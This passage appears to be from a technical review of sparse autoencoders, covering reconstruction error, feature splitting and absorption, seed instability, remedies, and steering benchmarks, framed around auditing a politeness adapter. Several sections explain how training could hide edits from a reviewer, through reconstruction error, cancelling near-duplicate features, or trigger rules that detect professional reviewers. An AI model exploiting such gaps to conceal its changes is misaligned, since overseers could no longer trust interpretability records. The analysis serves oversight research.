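Engels and colleagues studied what the remaining error, which they call dark matter, consists of. Their 2024 experiments covered 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the early tokens, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

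One regression predicts the size of the error from the activation x, and the other predicts the error vector itself:

‖e‖² ≈ a · x

e ≈ B x

The regressions learn the vector a and the matrix B. The regression for the error's size explained between 70% and 95% of the variance, and the one for the error vector explained between 15% and 72%, with lower values for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features. The size result isn't trivial, because in a test on Gemma 2 9B the full activation predicted the error's size much better than the token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active features or the model's loss did, except in the first few layers.

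When an SAE's dictionary lacks a feature, a linear map can predict the resulting error. Suppose that politeness and chess are perpendicular directions and the dictionary contains only politeness. On a polite message about chess, the error is the chess component of the activation x. This component is (u · x) u, where u is the chess direction, so the error is linear in x. If the SAE's errors were noise unrelated to x, B could not predict them.

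A linear map can't reproduce errors caused by a threshold, because the error jumps at the threshold. If an SAE sets politeness values below 1 to zero, a true value of 0.8 produces an error of 0.8 and a true value of 1.2 produces none.

Shrinkage does not fully explain why the error is linearly predictable from the activation x. If shrinkage were the only cause, the error would be a fraction of x, and its linear prediction would point in the same direction as x. The cosine between the prediction and x was only about 0.5.

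### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The regression gives a way to divide up the dark matter. Let N be the variance that remains unexplained when the linear prediction Bx is added to the SAE's reconstruction. Then

U(n) = [U(n) − U(∞)] + [U(∞) − N] + N

The term U(n) − U(∞) is the part of the error that a wider dictionary would remove. Engels and colleagues attribute it to missing features, including the rare concepts that small dictionaries tend to lack. The term U(∞) − N is linear error that would remain at any width, and N is nonlinear error.

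In the middle layers of both Gemma models, N stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of dictionary width when L0 was fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat. Wider SAEs also did worst on the tokens that narrower ones reconstructed badly, and the improvement with width came almost entirely from the linear part.

To explain this, they model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component. The error then consists of features the dictionary lacks, the dense component, and the SAE's mistakes in estimating the features it does have. A wider dictionary reduces only the error from missing features. They suspect that the SAE's estimation mistakes make up most of the nonlinear error.

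The limit on active features probably explains much of why nonlinear error stays constant as the dictionary widens. An SAE that can use about 60 features per token must omit the rest, and thresholds determine which ones it omits. A wider dictionary adds candidate features without raising that limit. This explanation would also fit the finding that nonlinear error falls when L0 rises.

The decomposition was tested on artificial activations built from an SAE's own features, so the missing parts were known. Noise was added to represent the dense component, and the estimate of that component had a correlation of 0.98 with the true amount. For errors introduced by the SAE, the correlation was 0.90. The method worked less well on sums of random vectors, so it depends on how a trained dictionary's directions are arranged. U(∞) is also an extrapolation, and the division of error between absent features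 and persistent linear error depends on its value.

Two further experiments tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ. New SAEs trained on each part left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the features from the linear error scored about 5 points higher for interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but modest. The nonlinear error also has some sparse structure, since an SAE could explain 41% of its variance.

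Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a good sparse code for each activation, without changing the dictionary reduced total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed nonlinear error. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a similar result in synthetic tests. Using the features of earlier components of the model helped slightly more, but these explained at most about 10% of the total error.

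*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same method to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations on clinical text only. These SAEs left a smaller error than Gemma Scope, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. A company could train an SAE on its own customer conversations and capture more of the features that matter for politeness there, but it would still have to decide what to do with the error that remained.

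A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. Anthropic's interpretability team made this its primary focus for years, but Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026 that the team had shifted substantially toward work likely to help AI safety within 18 months. The reasons given include a growing need to monitor models and investigate incidents, so the shift doesn't only reflect the team's judgment of SAEs. Still, it makes Anthropic less likely to produce a dictionary soon that reconstructs activations without error.

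### Whether the model uses the error

Models get worse when the SAE's reconstruction error is removed. Researchers who trace how features in one layer affect features in another often include this error as an unlabeled "error node", so that the nodes add up to the full activation. Engels and colleagues remark that circuit analysis relies on these large noise terms, which make circuits harder to interpret. Deleting the error node at one layer is the same as replacing the activation there with the SAE's reconstruction, so the loss increases in the table also measure how much the model depends on that node.

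Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction does more damage than a random change of the same length, which would suggest that SAEs miss something especially important. Two replies the same year, one by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel and the other by Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random direction in this comparison with the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and the extra damage disappeared.

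The replies use the better baseline. Activations hardly vary in most directions of a space with thousands of dimensions, and later layers may largely ignore those directions. The difference between two real activations lies in directions the model does use. The SAE's error seems to lie in similar directions, so it affects the model but isn't unusually harmful.

The replies also weaken the argument that the error must contain useful information because removing it harms the model's performance. Shifting the activation by the difference between two unrelated activations does as much harm, even though that difference contains nothing useful about the current text. The harm could therefore come from moving the activation to a value the model doesn't normally produce, whether or not the error contained useful information.

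The same doubt applies to the test of each part's effect on the loss. Engels and colleagues inserted reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each recovered a share of the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. So nonlinear error affects the loss about as much as linear error of the same size. But adding back either part also moves the activation closer to the original, which would improve performance even if only the distance between them mattered.

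A better reason to think the model uses the error is that what counts as error depends on the SAE. Suppose a dictionary of 16,000 features has no chess feature and one of 64,000 does. The chess component is then error under the first SAE and a labelled feature under the second, though the model does the same computation in both cases. So if the model uses the features that wide dictionaries find, it uses part of the error left by narrow ones. This argument is strong for features missing from the dictionary but much weaker for nonlinear error, which wider dictionaries don't convert into features.

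### ScopeSAE and error that seems not to matter

Zeng and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. For each token, their method, ScopeSAE, picks the layer whose activation most strongly supports the prediction of the next token, then trains one SAE on all the chosen activations. When they put the reconstructions back into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the loss fell by 0.20, meaning the model predicted text better without the reconstruction error.

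They explain this using the gradient of the next token's log-probability, the direction in which a small change to the activation most improves the prediction. The discarded part was almost perpendicular to this gradient, with an average absolute cosine of 0.010, while random directions would give 0.018. The reconstruction had a cosine of 0.042, higher than the original activation's 0.033. On this account, the SAE had filtered out material irrelevant to the prediction.

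When the part of the error perpendicular to the gradient was added back to the reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.33, so that part did affect the loss. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and the error amounted to about a quarter of the normalized activation's squared length. A change that large can have a big effect even if it is perpendicular to the gradient.

The loss fell by 0.44 on tokens where the original model's top guess was correct and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. Removing the error seems to have made the model more confident in its existing guesses, which helps on average if most of them are correct. The reconstructed model's output probabilities also moved further from the original's than with an ordinary TopK SAE. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the decoder to bring the outputs back toward the original, the loss ended up 0.07 above the original model's.

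Choosing layers by their support for the actual next token gives the method access to the answer, but this doesn't explain the improvement, because the loss also fell, by 0.21, when the model's own top guess was used instead. Applying the same choice of layers to ordinary SAEs trained separately at each layer raised the loss by 0.08. The improvement is therefore specific to ScopeSAE's training and doesn't show that the error of an ordinary SAE is harmless.

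Next-token prediction is also a narrow test for a project about politeness. The gradient at each token concerns only the prediction of the next token, but attention can carry the same activation to later tokens. A phrase suggesting that the user is a professional reviewer might not affect the prediction of the next word in the user's message but still affect the tone of the reply fifty words later. Such information could lie entirely in the part that Zeng and colleagues call orthogonal to the prediction.

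### How easily a trained rule could read the error

The regressions by Engels and colleagues imply that an adapter that takes the raw activation as input, like the one Ferrao and colleagues train, would need only one row of weights to estimate how badly the SAE reconstructs the current token. It could then learn a trigger rule that makes edits mainly where the dictionary does badly. With more weights it could also estimate much of the linear error's direction.

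A rule that uses only feature values has less information about the reconstruction error, but it still has some. In one Gemma 2 9B SAE, the reconstruction predicted half the variance of the nonlinear error, partly because the formula for the error includes the reconstruction. Any signal the rule used would at least have to pass through labelled features.

Training would use any of this only if the error contains something that improves the reward and that the features don't already supply. Testing this would require training a rule on the raw activation, replacing the error with one from an unrelated prompt, and checking whether the rule's edits change.

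## Comparisons between dictionaries: split, absorbed and missing features

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still be a poor vocabulary for recording what training did. Its features depend on the number of features in the SAE, the number it may use per token, and its random initial weights. If the politeness record changed whenever someone retrained the SAE, a reviewer could not be sure how much of it described the assistant. Researchers study this by training several SAEs on the same activations and comparing their features.

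### Feature splitting

Features tend to become narrower as dictionaries grow. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recount a standard example from base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text, while a larger dictionary had one for the letters, one for the digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary became two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-feature dictionary.

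A record can stay readable when a feature splits. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope dictionary with one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. They point out that both are easy to identify, and that having two may be more useful, depending on the task.

But splitting can hide the size of a change. Suppose a dictionary has split gratitude into eleven features, every pair of which has a cosine of 0.9, and training raises each of them by 1. The directions nearly coincide, so the edit has length

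√(11 + 110 × 0.9) = √110 ≈ 10.5

A reviewer who looked only at changes of 2 or more would see none of it.

### Absorption in the first-letter test

Absorption is harder to notice, because a feature's label looks right and the feature fails only in particular cases. Chanin and colleagues discovered it with a spelling task, where the right answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the first letter from the model's activations, and then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

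One dictionary of about 16,000 features contained a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it fired on every S token and nothing else. It fired on most S words but not on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. A different feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.

The direction of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Zeroing it damaged the model's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. Zeroing the feature had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. The model was therefore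 getting the first letter from a feature labelled only as "short".

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

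Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the SAE's training loss when one concept implies another. Suppose every expression of thanks is polite, but not everything polite is an expression of thanks. Let p and t be perpendicular unit vectors for politeness and thanks. The activation is then p for politeness without thanks and p + t for thanks.

| | Without absorption | With full absorption |
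|---|---|---|
| "Politeness" encoder | p | p − t |
| "Politeness" decoder | p | p |
| "Thanks" encoder | t | t |
| "Thanks" decoder | t | p + t |

Both versions reconstruct every activation perfectly. On a thanks token, the version without absorption sets both features to 1 and adds p and t. In the version with absorption, the politeness value is (p − t) · (p + t) = 0 and the thanks value is 1, so the thanks feature adds p + t by itself.

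The sparsity penalty is what distinguishes them. Take 100 tokens, of which 20 are polite without thanks and 5 express thanks. These match the firing rates in the paper's toy experiment. The feature values sum to

without absorption: 20 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 30

with absorption: 20 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 25

The error is zero in both cases, so the loss favors absorption, which has the smaller sum. Partial absorption gives sums between 30 and 25, so gradient descent can reduce the loss gradually.

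In the proof, the combined direction p + t has length 1.41, but SAEs usually keep their directions at length one. Shortening it to one raises the thanks value to 1.41 and the total to 27.1, still less than 30. A TopK SAE has no penalty on feature values, but absorption frees one of its k places for another feature, and Chanin and colleagues also observed absorption in TopK SAEs.

Absorption can occur even when the narrower concept doesn't always imply the general one. In one toy experiment, the narrower concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general feature fired at only 0.67, compared with 1.00 when its concept occurred alone. Real concepts often have exceptions like this, so many labelled features may activate weakly on cases their labels seem to cover.

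If an engineer clamps "politeness" to zero in the absorbed dictionary, the politeness in thanks tokens remains, because the feature is already at zero there. The same thing could happen with "agreement with the user" if a narrower feature, such as "agreement about medical questions", had absorbed part of it. A trigger rule that reads only feature values would also treat an expression of thanks as containing no politeness, and might add more politeness.

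The record can also mislead a reviewer. If the feature directions have length one, training would have to raise "thanks" by 1.41 and lower "politeness" by 1 to add t alone. The reviewer would see a large cut in "politeness", but the amount of p in the activation wouldn't change.

### Whether the features are basic units

A reviewer might hope for a canonical set of features, which Leask and colleagues define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken down further). They tested completeness and atomicity using SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

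One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add features from a larger dictionary and measure whether reconstruction improves. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve it. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no match above that threshold in the 768-feature SAE. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction was noticeably worse on text where this feature was active.

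The results on atomicity suggest that larger dictionaries also combine concepts. For example, a dictionary can represent three colors and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favors this arrangement once the dictionary is large enough.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts related to scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

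The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions are approximate. They imply that raising the Einstein feature adds some of the "German" direction to the activation, though they don't prove that the model builds the Einstein feature from those parts. A politeness feature could likewise contain components for deference or customer service that its label doesn't cover.

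### Missing features and rare concepts

Larger dictionaries cover more concepts, but even very large ones have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but its 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it occurs in the training text. Scaling Monosemanticity tested this on the Claude dictionaries with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that still fire). Only about 12 million of the 34 million features were live, so the threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion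 live features.

If the same rule held, a dictionary with 64,000 live features would usually have a feature for a concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, but usually not for one that occurs once in a million. This extrapolates from single-word concepts in one model.

As in the flattery example, training could still reach a missing concept by combining related features. If a dictionary had no feature for New York City, training could combine "large non-capital city" with "in New York state" to specify it. A trigger rule could identify professional reviewers by combining "journalism" with "comparing products". Every input to the rule would have a label, but none of the labels would mention reviewers.

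### Different seeds, different features

Nelson and colleagues' runs on Pythia-160M already showed that SAEs trained with the same settings can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the data and their order fixed and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. On one layer component of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, 30% were shared. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per SAE, 42% were shared. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

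Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. A record that used this feature might seem clear to a reviewer, even though another run of the same SAE would not have included that entry.

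*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and activations, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched features only by decoder direction. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap decreases as dictionaries get larger, and their dictionaries were at least twice as large.

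The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE for GPT-2, 16,384 features | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

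The older ReLU SAE is the most reproducible but reconstructs activations worst. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding that adding a penalty on feature values to a TopK SAE makes its most important features recur more often. More training helps only up to a point, as about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard for a match. Two directions with that cosine are about 45 degrees apart, and about half the squared length of one is orthogonal to the other. Even if every feature in a record were stable by this standard, rewriting the record in another dictionary could change the edit considerably.

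Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features matter less to the model than stable ones, at least individually. They removed features of each kind from the reconstruction, taking four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. But this test only measured the effect of features at their normal values. Training could push an unstable feature far above its normal range, so a feature with a small effect in ordinary use could still have a large effect in an edit.

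As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions differed, so they weren't random noise. The same pattern appeared in the paper's artificial data, in which 20 true features shared a two-dimensional plane and 80 others did not. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. For the 20, they found roughly the same plane each time but divided it up differently. The three directions at 120 degrees in the earlier example have the same ambiguity. A record could reliably show how far an edit moved within such a plane, but not which of the plane's features had changed.

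Good labels don't solve this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the SAEs' features could still score well, but few features recurred across seeds.

### Raising one near-duplicate and lowering another

Split features also make it possible to write an edit that neither label describes. Suppose a dictionary has features for "formal thanks" and "casual thanks", with directions a and b of length one and a cosine of 0.9. Training raises the formal feature by 1 and lowers the casual one by 1. The edit is a − b, and

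‖a − b‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2

so its length is 0.447. The cosine between the edit and the raised direction is

a · (a − b) / ‖a − b‖ = (1 − 0.9) / 0.447 = 0.224

which is an angle of about 77 degrees. It makes the same angle with the opposite of the lowered direction.

The part the two directions share, which accounts for 95% of the squared length of each, cancels. If that part is gratitude, the edit contains no gratitude, even though both entries in the record are about thanks. Only the difference between the directions remains. It might be formality, which a careful reviewer could guess from the labels, or something the labels omit, such as that the passages behind "formal thanks" mostly came from letters to reviewers.

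Limiting the sum of the changes during training greatly restricts such an edit. To reach length 1, each of the two features has to change by 2.24, for a total of 4.47, whereas a single feature pointing along the edit would have to change by only 1. Limiting the number of features barely restricts the edit, because it uses only two.

This is derived from the geometry of the two directions. The studies in this section compare dictionaries or steer with them, but none trains a model through one, so they provide no evidence on whether training would exploit such pairs. A cosine of 0.9 may also be unusually high for two features of the same dictionary. In the steering experiments described below, the nearest neighbors among candidate features mostly had cosines between 0.2 and 0.5. At a cosine of 0.5, the edit would be as long as either feature's change alone and would point 60 degrees away from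 the raised feature. This is closer to what the label suggests but still misleading.

These comparisons also can't show how much instability matters to a reviewer, because they don't include a training run. Two reviewers using different dictionaries could read different descriptions of the same edit and both make the right prediction. An experimenter could test this by training the same politeness adapter through SAEs from several seeds, giving each record to different reviewers, and asking them to predict the replies. The experiment would also show whether training tends to use stable features, split ones, or pairs that nearly cancel.

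### Remedies

The most direct remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary of 65,536 features trained for Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 features also had to reconstruct activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on. The loss adds up the errors of all these nested dictionaries.

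The thanks example shows why this works. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "politeness" but not for "thanks". On a thanks token, p + t, its squared error is 1 if "politeness" fires and 2 if it doesn't. Switching the general feature off now increases the error, and that increase can outweigh the gain in sparsity.

With an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter on average instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. That seems a good tradeoff for a system meant to produce readable records, although it protects only concepts general enough to appear in one of the smaller dictionaries.

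*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) instead requires the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, which prevents a feature from detecting one thing and writing something unrelated. In ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features, this reduced the share of dead features, which never fire, from about 20% to almost none. It also made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training. Part of that improvement may come from having fewer dead features, since a feature that never fires probably stays near its random starting direction.

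The constraint doesn't rule out absorption. In the absorbed version of the thanks example, the dot products are (p − t) · p = 1 for "politeness" and t · (p + t) = 1 for "thanks", so both features satisfy the constraint exactly. To prevent absorption, engineers would need to combine the constraint with something like the nested dictionaries.

Another option is to select features for reproducibility. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often, and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. This method requires training several SAEs, but only once per model.

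Grouping similar features can help with steering. Methods that steer toward a goal usually score each feature, for example by how much its activity differs between good and bad replies, and edit the highest-scoring ones. If a concept has split into several features, some of them may score too low to be edited. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, therefore also edit the nearest neighbors of the top features, with smaller changes for less similar ones. In the best case, this raised the success rate at making Llama 2 7B less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%. Most gains were smaller, some were close to zero, and one test on a larger model showed a slight loss.

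However, a feature's neighbors are a poor guide to its meaning. A feature for "strong frustration or anger" had a cosine of only 0.20 with a neighboring profanity feature, while a feature for medical test results had a cosine of 0.44 with a neighboring feature for punctuation marks. A reviewer who grouped features by cosine could therefore group unrelated labels and separate related ones.

Grouping could also hide the edit in the near-duplicate example. If the record added up the changes within each group, raising "formal thanks" by 1 and lowering "casual thanks" by 1 would appear as no change. A safer record would list the individual changes, the length of the combined edit, and its angle to each feature. The reviewer would then see that an edit had been made and that neither label described it.

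## Steering tests of whether features do what their labels say

The most direct way to check a feature's label is to turn the feature up and read what the model writes. In this section's tests, people or fixed formulas chose the edits, and no training adjusted them. The tests therefore show how well labels predict effects when the edits aren't optimized to raise a reward.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

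A label usually describes the text that activates a feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separately measured whether a feature detects a concept in the input and whether it produces that concept in the output.

Both measurements start from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to a feature's decoder direction. This lists the tokens the direction would promote if no later layer changed it. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among the top 20 on this list. For the output score, the researchers turn the feature up strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how far the best-placed token on the list rises in probability and rank.

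One feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers turned it up far enough to have an effect, the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for hair at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they turned it up to a moderate strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

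Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model mostly detected concepts, those in the last third mostly produced them, and few did both. Features in the layers between tended to have low input and output scores, perhaps because both scores depend on particular tokens. A feature can make replies more courteous without promoting any fixed list of words, so a low output score doesn't prove a feature can't steer the model.

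### AxBench and the replies to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early comparison of SAE steering with other ways to control a model. It uses 500 feature labels from Gemma Scope at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each method had to make the model include the labelled concept in its replies to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each reply three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

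The concepts came from the SAE's own labels, so the dictionary had a feature for each one, but SAE steering still averaged only 0.165. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. LoRA, which trains a small change to the weights, scored 0.615, and DiffMean, which only adds the difference between the model's average activations with and without the concept, scored 0.239.

Wu and colleagues also replaced each labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept in their own examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell to 0.157. They attribute part of the SAE's poor result to the labels, which often describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas.

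Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with high output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction per concept from examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeat test, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeat test, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

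The selected features came close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Some of the gain did not come from selection, because the repeat test gave higher scores even with all features included. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain these higher scores. Selection itself raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

The comparison also somewhat favors the SAE. Its selected average covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods' averages cover the whole list. In the sample of features from every layer, a threshold ten times looser removed about 60% of the features. A company that confined politeness training to features with strong output effects could use much less of the dictionary.

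Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They kept the 50 best matches per forum. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA for several forums, but below prompting. Their method also checked output scores, but dropping that check made little difference.

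So labels based on detection can predict effects, at least when the match is very close. This probably doesn't contradict the AxBench result, because Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches. The method did not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer well.

A reply can also score well and still be odd. With its alcohol feature turned up, Gemma correctly told a user how to say "good evening" in French, then advised them to drink responsibly. The reply scored 1.5 out of 2. With a China feature turned up, a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, produced a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it ignored the question. A "thanks" feature that worked like this would add thanks to replies whether or not they were called for.

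Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used a formula to choose many features at once, aiming for an edit that brings the rates at which features fire closer to their rates on example texts. The model had to write a question about a topic, and the edit had to determine the kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, edits of 100 features beat a prompt for five of the seven kinds. This comparison gives steering some advantage because it uses the best of many edit strengths. Fluency fell as the edits got stronger.

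As of late 2026, SAE steering can match light fine-tuning on well-chosen features and can beat a prompt on a narrow task, but prompting still leads on AxBench. Morise's edits are also weak evidence about the labels, because the formula doesn't use them. The edits show that a hundred features can together control a model, but a reviewer reading the list of features might still be unable to tell what kind of question to expect.

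### Side effects

A feature can do what its label says and also do other things. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) steered a model that writes radiology reports and counted intended changes, which matched the feature's label, and unintended ones, which didn't. Unintended changes were more common, and about 35% of cases showed no visible change. The count of unintended changes is probably somewhat inflated, because when the original report was only a vague line such as "No significant interval change", a more detailed steered report differed from it in many ways.

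It would help to know before steering which features are likely to cause side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) steered 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B, by adding one unit of the feature's direction. It measured stability, the average cosine between a feature's effect on the output in a single context and its average effect over all contexts. It also measured collateral change, the number of features in a later layer that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

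Duan could partly predict a feature's stability and collateral change from statistics collected before any steering, such as how many other decoder directions lie close to the feature's own. In GPT-2, features the method picked as clean were more stable and caused less collateral change. In Pythia they were reliably better only on stability, and in Llama and Gemma only on collateral change. The best predictors also differed by model. A company could use a screen like this to remove messy features before training, but it would have to fit the screen to its own model. The test also covers only small edits to one feature at a time.

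The side effects of steering have to be compared with those of ordinary fine-tuning. *CorrSteer* (2025) made this comparison for Gemma 2 2B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Steering changed 879 answers, 697 for the better and 182 for the worse. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but changed 2,724 answers, and the share of those changes that were for the worse was about twice as high. On the harder MMLU-Pro, however, 40 of the 91 answers that steering changed got worse.

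### Comparisons with random dictionaries

If steering works because an SAE has found the model's own concepts, a dictionary of random directions should do much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by training SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values. One version froze the decoder, another froze the encoder, and a third trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

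These restricted SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well automatic descriptions fit the features, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features. On causal editing, which tests whether features allow targeted changes to the model, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

The third version still leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start, while random directions in activation space have cosines close to zero. The learned part could do the steering while the random part has little effect on the later layers. Even so, the results make a good editing score weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, since a dictionary can get the same score when nearly two thirds of each direction's squared length is random.

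Random directions do worse when no training has adapted to them. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) steered an astronomy model to restore a readout that had collapsed. Edits from each of its 15 SAEs worked better than a random direction of the same length, but only two SAEs beat a simple difference in means. Changing only the SAE's random seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, so the result of a steering test with a single SAE may depend more on that SAE than on the method.

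### Whether the effects of features add up

Knowing exactly what each feature does by itself is enough for a reviewer to read a record only if the joint effect of an edit is roughly the sum of the features' separate effects. The SAE's decoder adds features together, but the later layers are nonlinear, so their response to several features together may differ from the sum of their responses to each one.

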